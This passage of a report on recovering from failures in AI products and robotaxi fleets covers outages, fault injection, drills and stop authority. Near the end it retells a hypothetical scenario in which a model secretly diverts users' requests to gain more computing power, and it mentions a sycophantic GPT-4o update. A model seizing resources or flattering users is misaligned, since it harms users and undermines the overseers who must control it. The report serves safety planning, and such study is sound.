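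The example's ratio of one worker to 40 cars is close to Waymo's. In February 2026 the company had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one to 43. But all seven companies that Markey asked declined to disclose how often their cars request help, so outsiders can't calculate how large a surge would overwhelm the staff. Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers. If so, the software should remove resolved requests from the queue immediately so that staff don't spend time on them during a crisis.

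### Waiting until the battery runs out

On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco's Presidio district among crowds leaving a fireworks display. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that some ran out of power and needed towing, and that many people in the area lost phone service. A stopped electric car still has to power its computers and sensors. Waymo blamed extreme traffic congestion and said it had affected "several" vehicles. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that the cars took hours to clear.

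Waiting was a safe response only for as long as the battery lasted, so it needed a time limit like any other entry in the team's table of failures. The limit must leave enough charge to get home:

longest safe wait = (charge left − charge needed to reach a depot) ÷ power used while waiting

A hypothetical car with 10 kWh left that needs 3 kWh for the drive and uses 2 kW while standing can wait 3.5 hours. A car that starts the evening with less charge should stay away from the fireworks. The calculation also assumes the depot can charge the car, which may not be true in a blackout.

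### Wuhan, March 31, 2026

The San Francisco cars stopped mainly because people were slow to answer them. In Wuhan, a city in central China, at least 100 driverless taxis stopped in one evening, and the cause remains unclear. They belonged to the internet company Baidu's Apollo Go service, which has more than 1,000 cars in the city, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

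Police began receiving reports at 8:57 PM. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) described some robotaxis stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. Police reported no injuries, although videos appeared to show that other vehicles had rear-ended some of them.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes how passenger Lu Guanggu's 20-minute trip took nearly two hours because the car stopped on an elevated ring road. The app showed the ride as still active, and nobody answered Lu's calls to customer service. After half an hour, a recorded message gave a "network issue" as the cause. The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because of the traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded.

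One other passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds and was told they could get out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). Another told reporters that the system had cut off several emergency calls and that customer service answered only after more than 20 attempts, according to Phoenix's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). When 100 cars stop together, the help line gets 100 calls at once, so its capacity belongs on the list of dependencies. An unlocked door is also a poor escape route on an elevated road, where a passenger depends on the car being able to reach the edge by itself.

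Reuters reported on April 1 that police had attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said they were still investigating. The next day, a city transport official promised that the authorities would publish their conclusions. In September, FintecDaily wrote that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or the fix, and no official finding appears to have been published since.

Any more specific explanation is conjecture. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University whom Wang quotes, thought it more likely that the cars had lost contact with the company's central system than that their driving software had failed. Press reports in August referred to a failure in the cloud. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary written 100 days after the event, states as fact that a lost connection made the cars stop where they were, but names no source. A lost connection is plausible because so many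 cars stopped together, and it fits the recorded message that Lu heard. However, a faulty instruction sent to every car could have produced the same pattern.

Self-driving cars have lost their connections before. *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive* describes how Cruise's cars in San Francisco lost contact with the company's servers at least four times within a few months in 2022, and how nearly 60 cars lost contact on June 28. Whatever happened in Wuhan, a car that loses contact should finish its trip or get out of traffic by itself, and a draft Chinese national standard would require something similar.

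Apollo Go returned cautiously. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that a national pause in robotaxi permits ended in July and that rides became available again in three outlying districts in August, after about four months. In late November, local authorities described road tests in one of those districts as preparation for restoring commercial service in stages, according to Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

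### Working from old data

A product that has lost a connection can often keep using its last copy of the data. How long it may do this depends on what the data is for. A clinic's opening hours from last week are probably still right, while a car's picture of an intersection is useless after a few seconds.

Old data can also be safe for one decision and unsafe for another. Suppose the refill assistant loses its connection to the patients' records and has only last night's copy. It can block an order for penicillin if the copy lists a penicillin allergy, but it can't approve the order if the copy lists no allergies, because a doctor may have recorded one this morning. So the assistant may use the old copy to stop an action but not to permit one. The software should record when each item was last confirmed and show clinicians that time instead of a general notice that data may be out of date.

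Advice can become outdated in the same way. Zoox wrote to Markey that its car won't follow guidance based on an outdated picture if that guidance conflicts with reality. Markey's office doubts such assurances because a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. It is not known whether a delayed picture contributed. A simple safeguard is to give every answer an expiry time, so that a "go ahead" that arrives 20 seconds late has no effect.

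### Retries that keep a service down

When a request fails, software usually tries again. Retrying works well for a brief fault that affects few requests, but during an outage it can prevent a service from recovering.

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally gets 800. After a short fault, every customer's software tries each failed request four times in quick succession, so the service faces 3,200 attempts a second. It can handle less than a third of them, and the rest time out and lead to more attempts, so the overload continues after the original fault ends. Retries also multiply when several layers of software make them. If an app, a gateway and a database library each make three attempts, one tap on a screen can cause 27 attempts to reach the database.

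The software can reduce this by doubling its waiting time after each failure, from one second to two, four and eight. It should also vary each wait at random, or all the customers' requests will return at the same moments. Longer waits only spread retries out, so the software should also limit the number of retries. If they are limited to a tenth of a product's requests, the load in the example peaks at 880 requests a second, which the service can handle. Only one layer should retry, and a request that changes something outside the product, such as an order, needs its idempotency key.

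Requests saved during an outage cause a second surge when the service returns. If the service is down for ten minutes and every customer request is saved, 480,000 are waiting when it comes back. With spare capacity for 200 a second, clearing them takes 40 minutes, four times as long as the outage. Products should therefore discard requests whose users have given up, and send the most urgent of the rest first.

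### Reconnecting safely

A device that has been out of contact may hold instructions that are no longer valid, and it may have missed new ones. If a clinician pressed stop during the outage, a refill assistant that reconnects and immediately sends its saved orders would be disobeying. It should do things in this order:

1. Ask whether anyone has stopped or restricted it, and whether its software version is still approved.
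2. Fetch current records, and compare its log of orders with the pharmacy's.
3. Discard any saved order that a newer prescription has replaced or that staff have already placed by phone.
4. Send the remaining orders gradually, with their original keys.

Staff who work by hand during the outage need a simple way to record what they did. Otherwise the assistant can't identify in step 3 which patients already have their medicine. If the two versions of a record differ, a person should choose between them, because the newest entry isn't always right.

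A restored connection may soon drop again, so the product should stay in its reduced-function mode until the link has held for some minutes. Devices should then rejoin at random times rather than all at once. Similarly, during the blackout, Waymo had its cars park and then return to its depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion.

### When a hosted AI model is unavailable

Most chatbots and agents depend on a company that hosts the model. To decide how much protection is worth paying for, the team needs to know how often that company's service fails and how long each failure lasts. Suppose two services are each down for ten hours a year, one in 60 ten-minute failures and the other in a single failure. The short failures would barely affect the refill assistant, since drafts can wait ten minutes. The long one would leave it without its model for a working day, and staff would have to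 handle the 160 refills that its fixed rules can't. For a product that answers live phone calls, the 60 short failures might be worse.

A provider's public incident list is a starting point, but it covers only what the provider noticed and chose to publish, and it may not match what one customer experienced. A team can get better data by sending each model it uses a small test question every minute, from wherever the product runs, and checking that an answer arrives and is correct. The team can then calculate its own failure rate and typical repair time for each model.

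Long outages are too rare to measure this way. By the rule of three, a year without one is consistent with a true rate of up to three a year. The team should plan for an outage of a day or more even if it has never seen one.

### Switching to a second provider

A backup account with another company's model protects against outages, but less than it would if the two providers' failures were independent. If each provider is down 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year, independent failures would overlap for only about 13 minutes a year. If a fifth of one provider's downtime comes from something the other also depends on, the product will still lose almost nine hours a year.

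Shared dependencies are often hidden. Two AI companies may rent computers in the same data centre or use the same network company. Two accounts may even lead to the same model, because some firms resell others' models under their own names. The program that decides which provider gets each request is also a shared dependency, as is the clinic's own internet connection. The team should ask each provider where it runs the model and which outside services it needs, although it may not get a full answer.

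The second model will also behave differently. The two models may format tool calls differently, so a pharmacy request that works from one may fail from the other. A prompt tuned for one can make the other too cautious or too wordy, and a confidence score of 0.9 may not mean the same thing from both. The team needs a separate release bundle for each provider and must retest the spare whenever its provider changes the model. Sending the spare about 2% of ordinary drafts throughout the year, eight a day in the clinic, would reveal an expired password or a changed format early, but it would not measure small differences in quality.

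Some preparation has to happen before an outage. For example, a clinic needs a contract covering its patients' records, and perhaps the patients' agreement, before it can send those records to a second company.

When a provider fails, many of its customers will switch to the same backup, which may not have room for them all. Suppose provider A handles 60% of all requests and provider B handles 30%, with room for a fifth more. If A fails and a quarter of its customers' requests move to B, B's load rises by half, and it has to refuse about one request in five. It may well start with customers who have just switched. So a backup account that works in a quiet week may fail when the team needs it. The team can pay for reserved capacity, or plan to send only its most urgent work.

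Switching too quickly is also a mistake. The outage may end before the switch helps, and every switch risks errors in half-finished work. The refill assistant could hold its drafts for 30 minutes before switching, because the delay harms no patient. A product for live phone calls might switch after a few seconds, but only for new calls. In either case, a request that timed out at the first provider may still finish, and the software must ignore its late answer. Otherwise, the refill assistant may give the clinic two drafts for one patient.

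A small open model on the clinic's own computer works without an internet connection and isn't affected by the rush. It will probably be less accurate than either provider's model, and it needs upkeep all year for a few days' use. The clinic's fixed rules already handle most refills without any model, so the second provider might not be worth its cost for this product.

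## Testing recovery before it is needed

A team learns whether a fallback works only by using it, and most fallbacks are rarely used. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, caused an outage with one of its own recovery tools. Engineers used a kill switch, a control that quickly disables a rule, to turn off an internal test program (Cloudflare, 2025). The switch had worked before, but nobody had applied it to this type of rule, and it triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. The outage affected customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic and lasted 25 minutes, until engineers reversed the change.

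### A test programme in order

It makes sense to start with tests that take little effort and can't hurt anyone, because a fallback that fails when tested on its own will also fail in a full drill. This programme for the refill assistant is a hypothetical example.

| Test | Fault | Expected response | Time limit | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each fallback alone | The model is unavailable | Fixed rules renew unchanged prescriptions and send the rest to staff | 1 minute | The drafts, next to a pharmacist's own list |
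| Faults in a simulator | The allergy list is wrongly empty | The assistant orders nothing and asks a clinician | Before any order | A log showing that the empty list reached the assistant |
| Rollback on a copy of the live system | The records include a week of entries by the new version | The old version reads every entry correctly | 30 minutes | Each machine's bundle hash, and a count of unreadable entries |
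| Network cut during real tasks | The pharmacy connection drops just after an order leaves | The assistant finds out whether the order arrived before sending it again | Alarm within 10 minutes | The pharmacy's records, matched with the clinic's log |
| Stop control under load | Twice the usual number of orders are in progress, and one process has frozen | No further order leaves, and staff get a list of unknown outcomes | 5 seconds | The time of the last order the pharmacy received |
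| Unannounced drill | A bad update arrives while the clinical lead is on leave | The staff on duty withdraw it and trace its orders | 2 hours | Times from the machines' own logs |

The team should test whether each fallback works when a system returns wrong data, as well as when it doesn't respond. In October 2025, a fault at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, disrupted services for more than a day. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the company had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if requests to that system failed. During the outage, the system returned invalid data instead, so the bypass didn't activate and the site locked out legitimate customers.

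A rollback rehearsal should do more than check for a message that last night's backup succeeded. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a US government guide for organisations that use electronic health records, recommends restoring the complete system and its data from the off-site backup, ideally every month. The network test can use real prescription refills if they aren't urgent and someone is ready to phone the pharmacy. The stop test should cover every kind of work the product does, because Cloudflare's switch failed on the one kind of rule that nobody had tried.

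Unannounced drills test both staff and emergency procedures. Google has run disaster drills since 2006, and *Weathering the Unexpected* describes how the organisers keep experts and managers from taking part. In the first drill, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40. During another call, somebody put the whole line on hold. In another drill, a data centre running on generators had to buy diesel without the usual approvers. An employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card because nobody there knew where to find the emergency spending procedure.

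A drill can also reveal that staff need the broken system to repair it. Cloudflare's engineers reach their own tools through Cloudflare's products. After its outages, Cloudflare set up backup access to 18 key services, and on April 7, 2026, more than 200 staff practised using it.

### Fault injection and chaos engineering

Several of these tests use fault injection, deliberately causing a fault to see how a system responds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of fault injection from early tools that imitated hardware faults in processors and memory to later ones that lose, delay or duplicate network messages.

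Chaos engineering applies the idea to live systems. Netflix developed it with a program called Chaos Monkey, which switches off randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) report in *Chaos Engineering* that Netflix's engineers came to design every service to survive such a loss. Basiri and colleagues argue for testing on the live system because no test copy reproduces everything about it, including how real users behave.

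A chaos experiment is an orderly test of how a system handles failure. Netflix's bookmarks service, for example, remembers where each viewer stopped watching. If it fails, people should still be able to watch, though they may have to find their place again.

1. Engineers choose a measure of normal service. Netflix counts how many people start a video each second.
2. They predict that the measure will hold up without bookmarks.
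3. They make bookmarks fail for a random 1% of users and leave another 1% alone for comparison.
4. They look for a difference between the two groups.

An AI product needs a different measure, because a chatbot that starts giving wrong answers may still give as many answers as before. The refill clinic could count the orders an auditor judges correct, although it would get that number hours later.

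### When the test itself does harm

Deliberately breaking a live system can hurt its users. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius* notes that the Chernobyl disaster began with a test of a backup power source for the reactor's coolant pumps. It also reports that some of its authors' experiments affected more users than intended and needed an emergency stop. Google's drills have caused accidental outages and lost revenue.

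Each test needs limits set in advance and an automatic way to stop it. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) lists Netflix's rules. Experiments run only from 9 to 5 on weekdays, when engineers are at work. Together they may affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region, and none may run while Netflix is moving traffic away from a region that is having problems. An experiment stops early if it hurts customers too much. Because the company's main monitoring data can be five minutes old, a separate program reports successful video starts every second.

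Google requires a plan for reversing each test, and a central team monitors all the tests. If owners already know their service would fail, they can skip the test, but Google records the service as having failed. Being sure that a service would pass is not an accepted reason to skip.

With such limits, testing can cause little disruption. Suppose a product with 100,000 users turns off a minor feature for 1% of them for ten minutes every month. The tests disrupt about 2,000 user-hours a year. If an untested fallback failed in a real outage and everyone lost two hours, the outage would disrupt 200,000 user-hours. The tests are worth running if they lower the yearly chance of such an outage by more than one percentage point.

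This reasoning applies to faults that cause inconvenience, but not to those that could cause serious injury. Giving even one patient a wrong dose as a test is unacceptable, and an automatic stop can't undo it. The team should test faults like that in a simulator or on copies of real requests, even though such tests are less realistic. Where a live test is acceptable, the team should first check that its abort control works.

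### Faults peculiar to AI

Most fault injection tools make something crash or slow down. An AI product also needs tests in which everything appears to work.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models through 24 simulated multi-step tasks, such as booking travel, and injected one fault into each test run. The agents treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a believable but wrong value, such as a number moved by 20 to 60%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the tool had worked, so some of the apparent detections were probably luck. Adding an instruction to check every result made no measurable difference in the only two models given it. The models are not the newest and the tasks were not real, but the gap is large enough that a team should test whether its own agent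 notices believable wrong values.

Zhou and colleagues disrupted messages between cooperating agents in more than 29,000 runs. Among the failed runs with complete records, 20.7% showed no immediate sign of trouble, and the share rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing. Changing how the agents were connected rescued 19 to 27% of the failed runs in a matched comparison, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5%. When a recovery test fails, adding a second route for the information may therefore help more than switching to a better model.

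To test whether an alarm catches slow decline, the team can replace a few more drafts with bad ones each day in a test copy, so that the share of bad drafts rises from 2% to 5% over six days. An alarm that compares each day with the day before may never go off, because no single step is large. The test would show that the alarm needs to compare each day with a fixed starting point instead.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark that can override a guardrail's verdict. The clinic could similarly simulate a failed monitor by freezing its audit dashboard at yesterday's figures and seeing how long staff take to notice. Sending the monitor a known bad draft every morning, and blocking that draft from the pharmacy, would reveal a real failure sooner.

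Ready-made tools for testing recovery from corrupted memory are scarce. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can disturb messages between agents, model calls and tool calls, but lists memory faults as future work. A team can plant a false note in a test copy of the assistant, let it work for a simulated week, and count how many of the affected refills staff can trace.

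The Flying article *Are Airlines Training Pilots for the Real World?* criticises airlines for having pilots practise one emergency at a time, although real emergencies often combine several faults. Agents may have a similar weakness. According to *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), an earlier benchmark found that agents designed to reflect on their mistakes coped worse with combined stress than simpler agents. Ten single faults make 45 pairs, so the team should start with pairs that share a cause, such as a power cut that disables both the internet connection and the phones.

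For every injected fault, the log must show that it reached the product. In Kraishan's study, the agent never called the affected tool in more than a quarter of the trials meant to test a missing tool or a renamed input, and Kraishan rightly excluded them. A team that counted those trials would record successes against a fault that never happened. The stated fault rate can mislead too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) injects faults into 20% of calls by default, but allows three retries with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. Only about 2% of calls fail for good:

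0.20 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

The team should also repeat the task without any fault. In Kraishan's study, two fault-free runs by the same model reached the same result only 63.3% of the time. Against that baseline, only a missing tool clearly made the outcome worse, lowering agreement between runs to 39.9%. A team that compared each faulty run with a single fault-free run would have mistaken ordinary variation for the effect of the other faults.

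### Why fleet-wide failures need fleet-scale tests

Before the San Francisco blackout, a test of one robotaxi at a dark traffic light would probably have gone well, because a remote worker would have answered immediately. Testing one device at a time doesn't reveal the delays that occur when many devices need help at once.

In October 2025, an AWS outage continued after engineers had repaired the original fault. A control system had to renew its connection to each of the physical servers it managed, and there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, so the system made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers eventually limited new work and restarted some of the control machines, and the system recovered about three hours after the original repair.

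A smaller test would miss this. Suppose a control system can reconnect 20 devices a second, and each device gives up after five minutes and tries again. A test with 1,000 devices would pass easily, because everything would reconnect in 50 seconds. At the full size of 10,000 devices, the system would need more than eight minutes, so about 4,000 devices would give up and send new requests while it was still working through their old ones.

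Live tests are kept small for safety, so an experiment on 1% of users can't reveal this kind of overload. Once a month, Netflix acts as if an entire Amazon region had failed and moves that region's traffic elsewhere. A robotaxi company can test for overload without stopping its whole fleet in the street by having 1,000 simulated cars request help from its real staff and software. AWS is adding tests of the reconnection process to its existing large-scale tests.

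### What to measure

Six measures cover most drills and real incidents. All the times start when the fault starts, not when somebody reports it.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Time to notice | Until a person knows that something is wrong |
| Time to contain | Until the fault causes no new harm |
| Time to restore | Until checks confirm that full service is back |
| Data lost | Records or finished work that nobody can recover |
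| Harm during recovery | Harm from the fault or the response before service is back, including people who still need a correction |
| False activations | Times a recovery measure started without a fault that called for it |

Timing each stage of a recovery separately shows where improvement would help. In Cloudflare's outage of December 2025, automatic alerts led the company to declare an incident after 3 minutes, so a faster alarm could have saved 3 minutes at most. Engineers took another 21 minutes to reverse the change, and the reversal took 1 minute to spread.

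The team has to decide in advance when service counts as restored. AWS identified the cause of its outage after 50 minutes and repaired it after 2 hours and 37 minutes. Customers could launch new virtual machines normally after 14 hours, and the last of the affected data warehouses recovered after 28 hours. A report that gave only the repair time would be accurate but badly understate the disruption.

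Recovery mechanisms can cause harm when they activate by mistake. During the same outage, health checks wrongly marked working machines as faulty, and an automatic failover removed them from service. Some customers then had too little capacity until engineers turned the failover off. AWS has promised to limit how much capacity this mechanism can remove.

### What a run of successes proves

After a series of successful tests, it is natural to ask how reliable the recovery measure is. If its true reliability is R, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. To support reliability R with confidence C, a team needs enough successes to make a lucky run unlikely:

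n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

Quality Digest calculates that demonstrating 95% reliability at 95% confidence takes 59 successes without a failure. If the true reliability were only 95%, a run that long would happen just under 5% of the time. For 99% reliability, the same calculation gives 299 successes. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation.

Allowing one failure changes the number of trials needed to 93 for 95% reliability and 473 for 99%. The team must choose the plan before testing begins, just as it must set the dates for widening a release in advance.

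Full drills are too rare to show that recovery is highly reliable. At four a year, 59 drills would take almost 15 years, and a single year's four successes would support a reliability of only about 47%. The product would also change many times in that time, and a success with an older version is weak evidence about the current one.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and representative, and drills rarely are. The same engineers respond each time and remember the previous answer. Staff who expect a drill are unusually alert. Organisers prefer to hold drills on quiet weekday mornings rather than holiday weekends, and they choose faults they can imagine. An automated test can run 299 times in a night, but if every run cuts the same connection at the same point, the runs mostly repeat a single case.

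Measuring reliability suits small automatic parts, such as a timer or a stop signal, that are tested with varied faults, loads and timings. But a recovery that needs five independent steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds only about 95% of the time. A full drill is better for finding weaknesses than for measuring reliability, and one informative failure may be more useful than several successes.

### A complete drill

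In this invented drill, the refill assistant's maker supplies 500 clinics, which together request about 20,000 refills an hour. A faulty update reaches 1% of that traffic, or about 200 refills an hour. In 10% of its drafts, the updated assistant renews a medicine that a doctor has stopped.

The organisers send copies of 200 requests an hour to the faulty update, and its orders go to a test pharmacy. Real refills still go through the old version, so no patient is at risk. The alarms and dashboards monitor the update as if it were live, and the engineer on call doesn't know it's a drill. The organisers will stop the drill if a test order reaches a real pharmacy, a real refill is delayed by more than 15 minutes, or a real incident begins.

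| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The update starts receiving requests |
| 10:28 | Auditors mark a third dangerous draft, which sets off an alarm |
| 10:33 | The engineer on call answers the alarm |
| 10:45 | The engineer cancels the update's permission to order and freezes other releases |
| 10:52 | The rollback begins |
| 11:10 | The rollback tool reports success, but one of 12 servers still has the update's hash |
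| 11:24 | All 12 servers have the old version's hash |
| 12:15 | Auditors have read 59 new drafts and found no stopped medicines |
| 12:40 | Staff report that they have cancelled every wrong order |

If the fault had still affected 10% of drafts, the chance of finding 59 good drafts in a row would have been only about 1 in 500. But if one server in 12 had kept the update, an audit of 59 drafts would have missed it about 61% of the time, so the audit couldn't replace the hash check.

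| Measure | Limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 45 minutes | 33 minutes | Pass |
| Time to contain | 60 minutes | 45 minutes | Pass |
| Time to restore | 3 hours | 2 hours 15 minutes | Pass |
| Data lost | None | None | Pass |
| Harm during recovery | No wrong order left in place | 9 of 15 left in place | Fail |
| False activations | None | None | Pass |

The drill fails because staff searched for wrong orders only from 10:28, when the alarm sounded, although the updated system had been placing orders since 10:00. In a real incident, nine patients could have received a medicine their doctor had stopped. The company changes its search tool to take the starting time from the release record, repeats the search a week later, and schedules another full drill for a weekend. That drill should also involve some clinics, because this one couldn't show whether clinicians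 would notice the error or how long it takes to reach patients by phone.

### What an outside assessor should ask for

An assessor can't judge recovery from a written plan, and a company's own rating of itself is only a starting point. ONC's guide asks health organisations to rate themselves on a five-step scale, but it also recommends keeping a log of all downtime tests, which an outsider can check. For an AI product, an assessor should ask for:

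- the complete log of tests, including failed and aborted ones, with the release bundle used in each
- original machine logs for a few tests, showing that the fault occurred and when each step happened
- the results of a full restore, with the restored records compared against the originals
- the names of the people who responded, and whether they had advance notice
- the repair made after each failure, and the repeated test
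- a list of false activations and of real incidents, with the same six measures
- the limits and abort conditions for live tests.

The most convincing evidence that recovery works is a test that the assessor chooses and watches, because the company cannot prepare for it. The test can be as simple as asking the person on duty to find the plan, call the emergency number and roll back an update on a test copy. However, one success is still weak evidence of reliability.

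Some signs suggest that a recovery plan may not work when it is needed. A test log with no failures usually means that the tests were too easy or that somebody left out the bad results. Other signs are that the latest test is older than the current model, that the plan's author led every drill, or that the time limits are round numbers nobody has compared with a measured result. The only copy of the plan may also be on the system it is meant to restore. ONC recommends keeping a paper copy in each clinical unit and another off site, and having a way to reach staff that doesn't depend on the failed system. An assessor can check for both in a few minutes.

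## Deciding who may order a stop, and what the law requires

In the refill drill, the engineer on call withdrew the update without asking anyone. Engineers who lack that authority can spend hours looking for someone to approve a rollback that takes minutes. After the Cruise crash, staff asked whether to ground the fleet, but the decision belonged to two executives, who refused. During the San Francisco blackout, the mayor personally contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

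### From limiting one user to full withdrawal

People hesitate to order a stop if the only choice is to shut everything down. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists four kinds of smaller steps, plus shutdown. The paper is about catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models, but the same steps suit ordinary faults. This table applies them to the company that supplies the refill assistant to 500 clinics. Everything after the first column is invented.

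| Correction | Example | Who may order it, at any hour | Enough evidence | Who may restore service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict some users | Cut off a clinic whose account sends strange requests | Support worker on duty | One credible report | Support manager |
| Limit how often people use it | Cap orders per hour | Software, or the engineer on call | Twice the usual number of orders | Engineer on call |
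| Remove an ability | Cancel permission to order | Engineer on call | Three dangerous drafts | Clinical safety lead, after an audit |
| Prohibit a use | Send all blood-thinner refills to staff | Engineer on call or clinical safety lead | One dangerous draft of that kind | Clinical safety lead, after tests with that medicine |
| Shut down | Stop the assistant in every clinic | Either of them, alone | Wrong orders that continue after a smaller step, or a cause nobody can identify | Clinical safety lead and an outside clinician, together |

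A company can combine these steps, for example by shutting out most users but still serving a short list of customers, such as emergency services, who would be in danger without the product. But in one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company decides against keeping its trusted customers connected during an attack because the attackers could take over those customers' accounts.

None of these corrections works on copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

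### How much evidence, and at what hour

Waiting for proof lets the harm continue, while stopping at every complaint makes the product useless. A rough rule is to stop if:

chance that the fault is real > harm the stop would do ÷ harm it would prevent if the fault is real

Suppose shutting down the refill assistant for an hour does a twentieth of the harm of an hour-long fault. The engineer should then stop it if they think a fault is more than 5% likely. If the clinics had no way to handle refills by hand, the shutdown might do half as much harm as the fault, and the engineer would need to be more than 50% sure. A good fallback therefore lets a team act on weaker evidence, and so act sooner.

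O'Brien and colleagues imagine a fault that starts at one in the morning, when about 15% of a model's replies stop matching users' questions. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a list of essential customers, who keep receiving bad replies. By five o'clock, the security team has concluded that somebody has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader checks the company's written plan, decides that the danger justifies a shutdown without further approval, and orders one. The team later discovers that the model itself was diverting other users' requests to get more computing power. If the leader had had to wait until eight o'clock for a signature, the essential customers would have received bad replies for three more hours.

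In the scenario, both automatic triggers and people can order a stop. Automatic triggers suit faults that cause irreversible harm before anyone can react, while people must handle faults for which nobody set a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues also point to the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line pause it. Amazon has similarly let its customer support staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. Giving many people this authority leads to more needless stops, so it works best for steps that are easy to reverse. Managers must also accept some needless stops without blaming anyone, or staff will no longer use the power.

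Restoring service should take more agreement than stopping it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend extensive testing, ideally with outside auditors, before a developer brings back a model it withdrew as dangerous. They cite the COVID-19 vaccine trials, which companies paused when a participant fell ill. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. That much review would be excessive for a faulty prompt, but independent review is useful for small repairs too. An engineer who has promised customers a quick repair shouldn't be the only person who decides whether it works.

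### Commercial pressure against acting

A company that withdraws a model loses revenue, may lose customers to a less careful competitor, and may break contracts that promise a minimum level of availability. The pressure to keep a model available grows as other companies build products on it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Few other products could have depended on either one by then.

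Some of this pressure is easy to reduce in advance. Contracts can allow emergency restrictions, promise credits for lost service, and require customers in safety-critical fields to maintain a fallback. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that developers could share the losses from a withdrawal through a mutual insurance fund, as shipowners do for large claims. The paper doesn't test whether these proposals would change a company's decision.

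OpenAI has since shown that a developer will withdraw a version many users like. It rolled back the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. But the previous version was ready to replace it, so OpenAI could do this without interrupting service or losing its customers. The decision would be harder if the previous version had the same dangerous ability, because rolling back would not remove it.

Developers' published safety frameworks have also begun to name who decides. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as first published in December 2023, left decisions to the company's leadership and let the board reverse them. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had, the chief executive and a designated officer could approve temporary measures, such as blocking some responses or substituting a less capable model.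 If those weren't enough, the company would withdraw the model. Both documents dealt with catastrophic risks and relied on senior people, so a company still needs a separate plan for an ordinary fault that happens at night. A company can also rewrite its own framework, which is one reason to want legal requirements.

### Binding law and guidance

The official requirements differ in legal force, and the most general of them doesn't apply yet.

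| Requirement | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 15 and 20 | Binding law | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's autonomous vehicle regulations | Binding law | Adopted in April 2026, with some duties starting later |
| China's pause on new robotaxi permits | Government order | Reportedly ended in July 2026 |
| US guidance on change control plans for medical devices | Guidance | Final version issued in August 2025 |
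| Guidance from CISA and partners on AI in industrial control | Guidance | Published in December 2025 |

The three EU articles cover "high-risk" AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the regulation the first formal set of amendments to the AI Act. The articles now apply from December 2, 2027, to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

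Even then, the rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay exempt for years, which gives its maker a reason to put off a redesign. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change.

### What the rules demand of stop controls and fallbacks

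The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A button that only ends the program therefore isn't enough if it leaves the machine the program controls in an unsafe state. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

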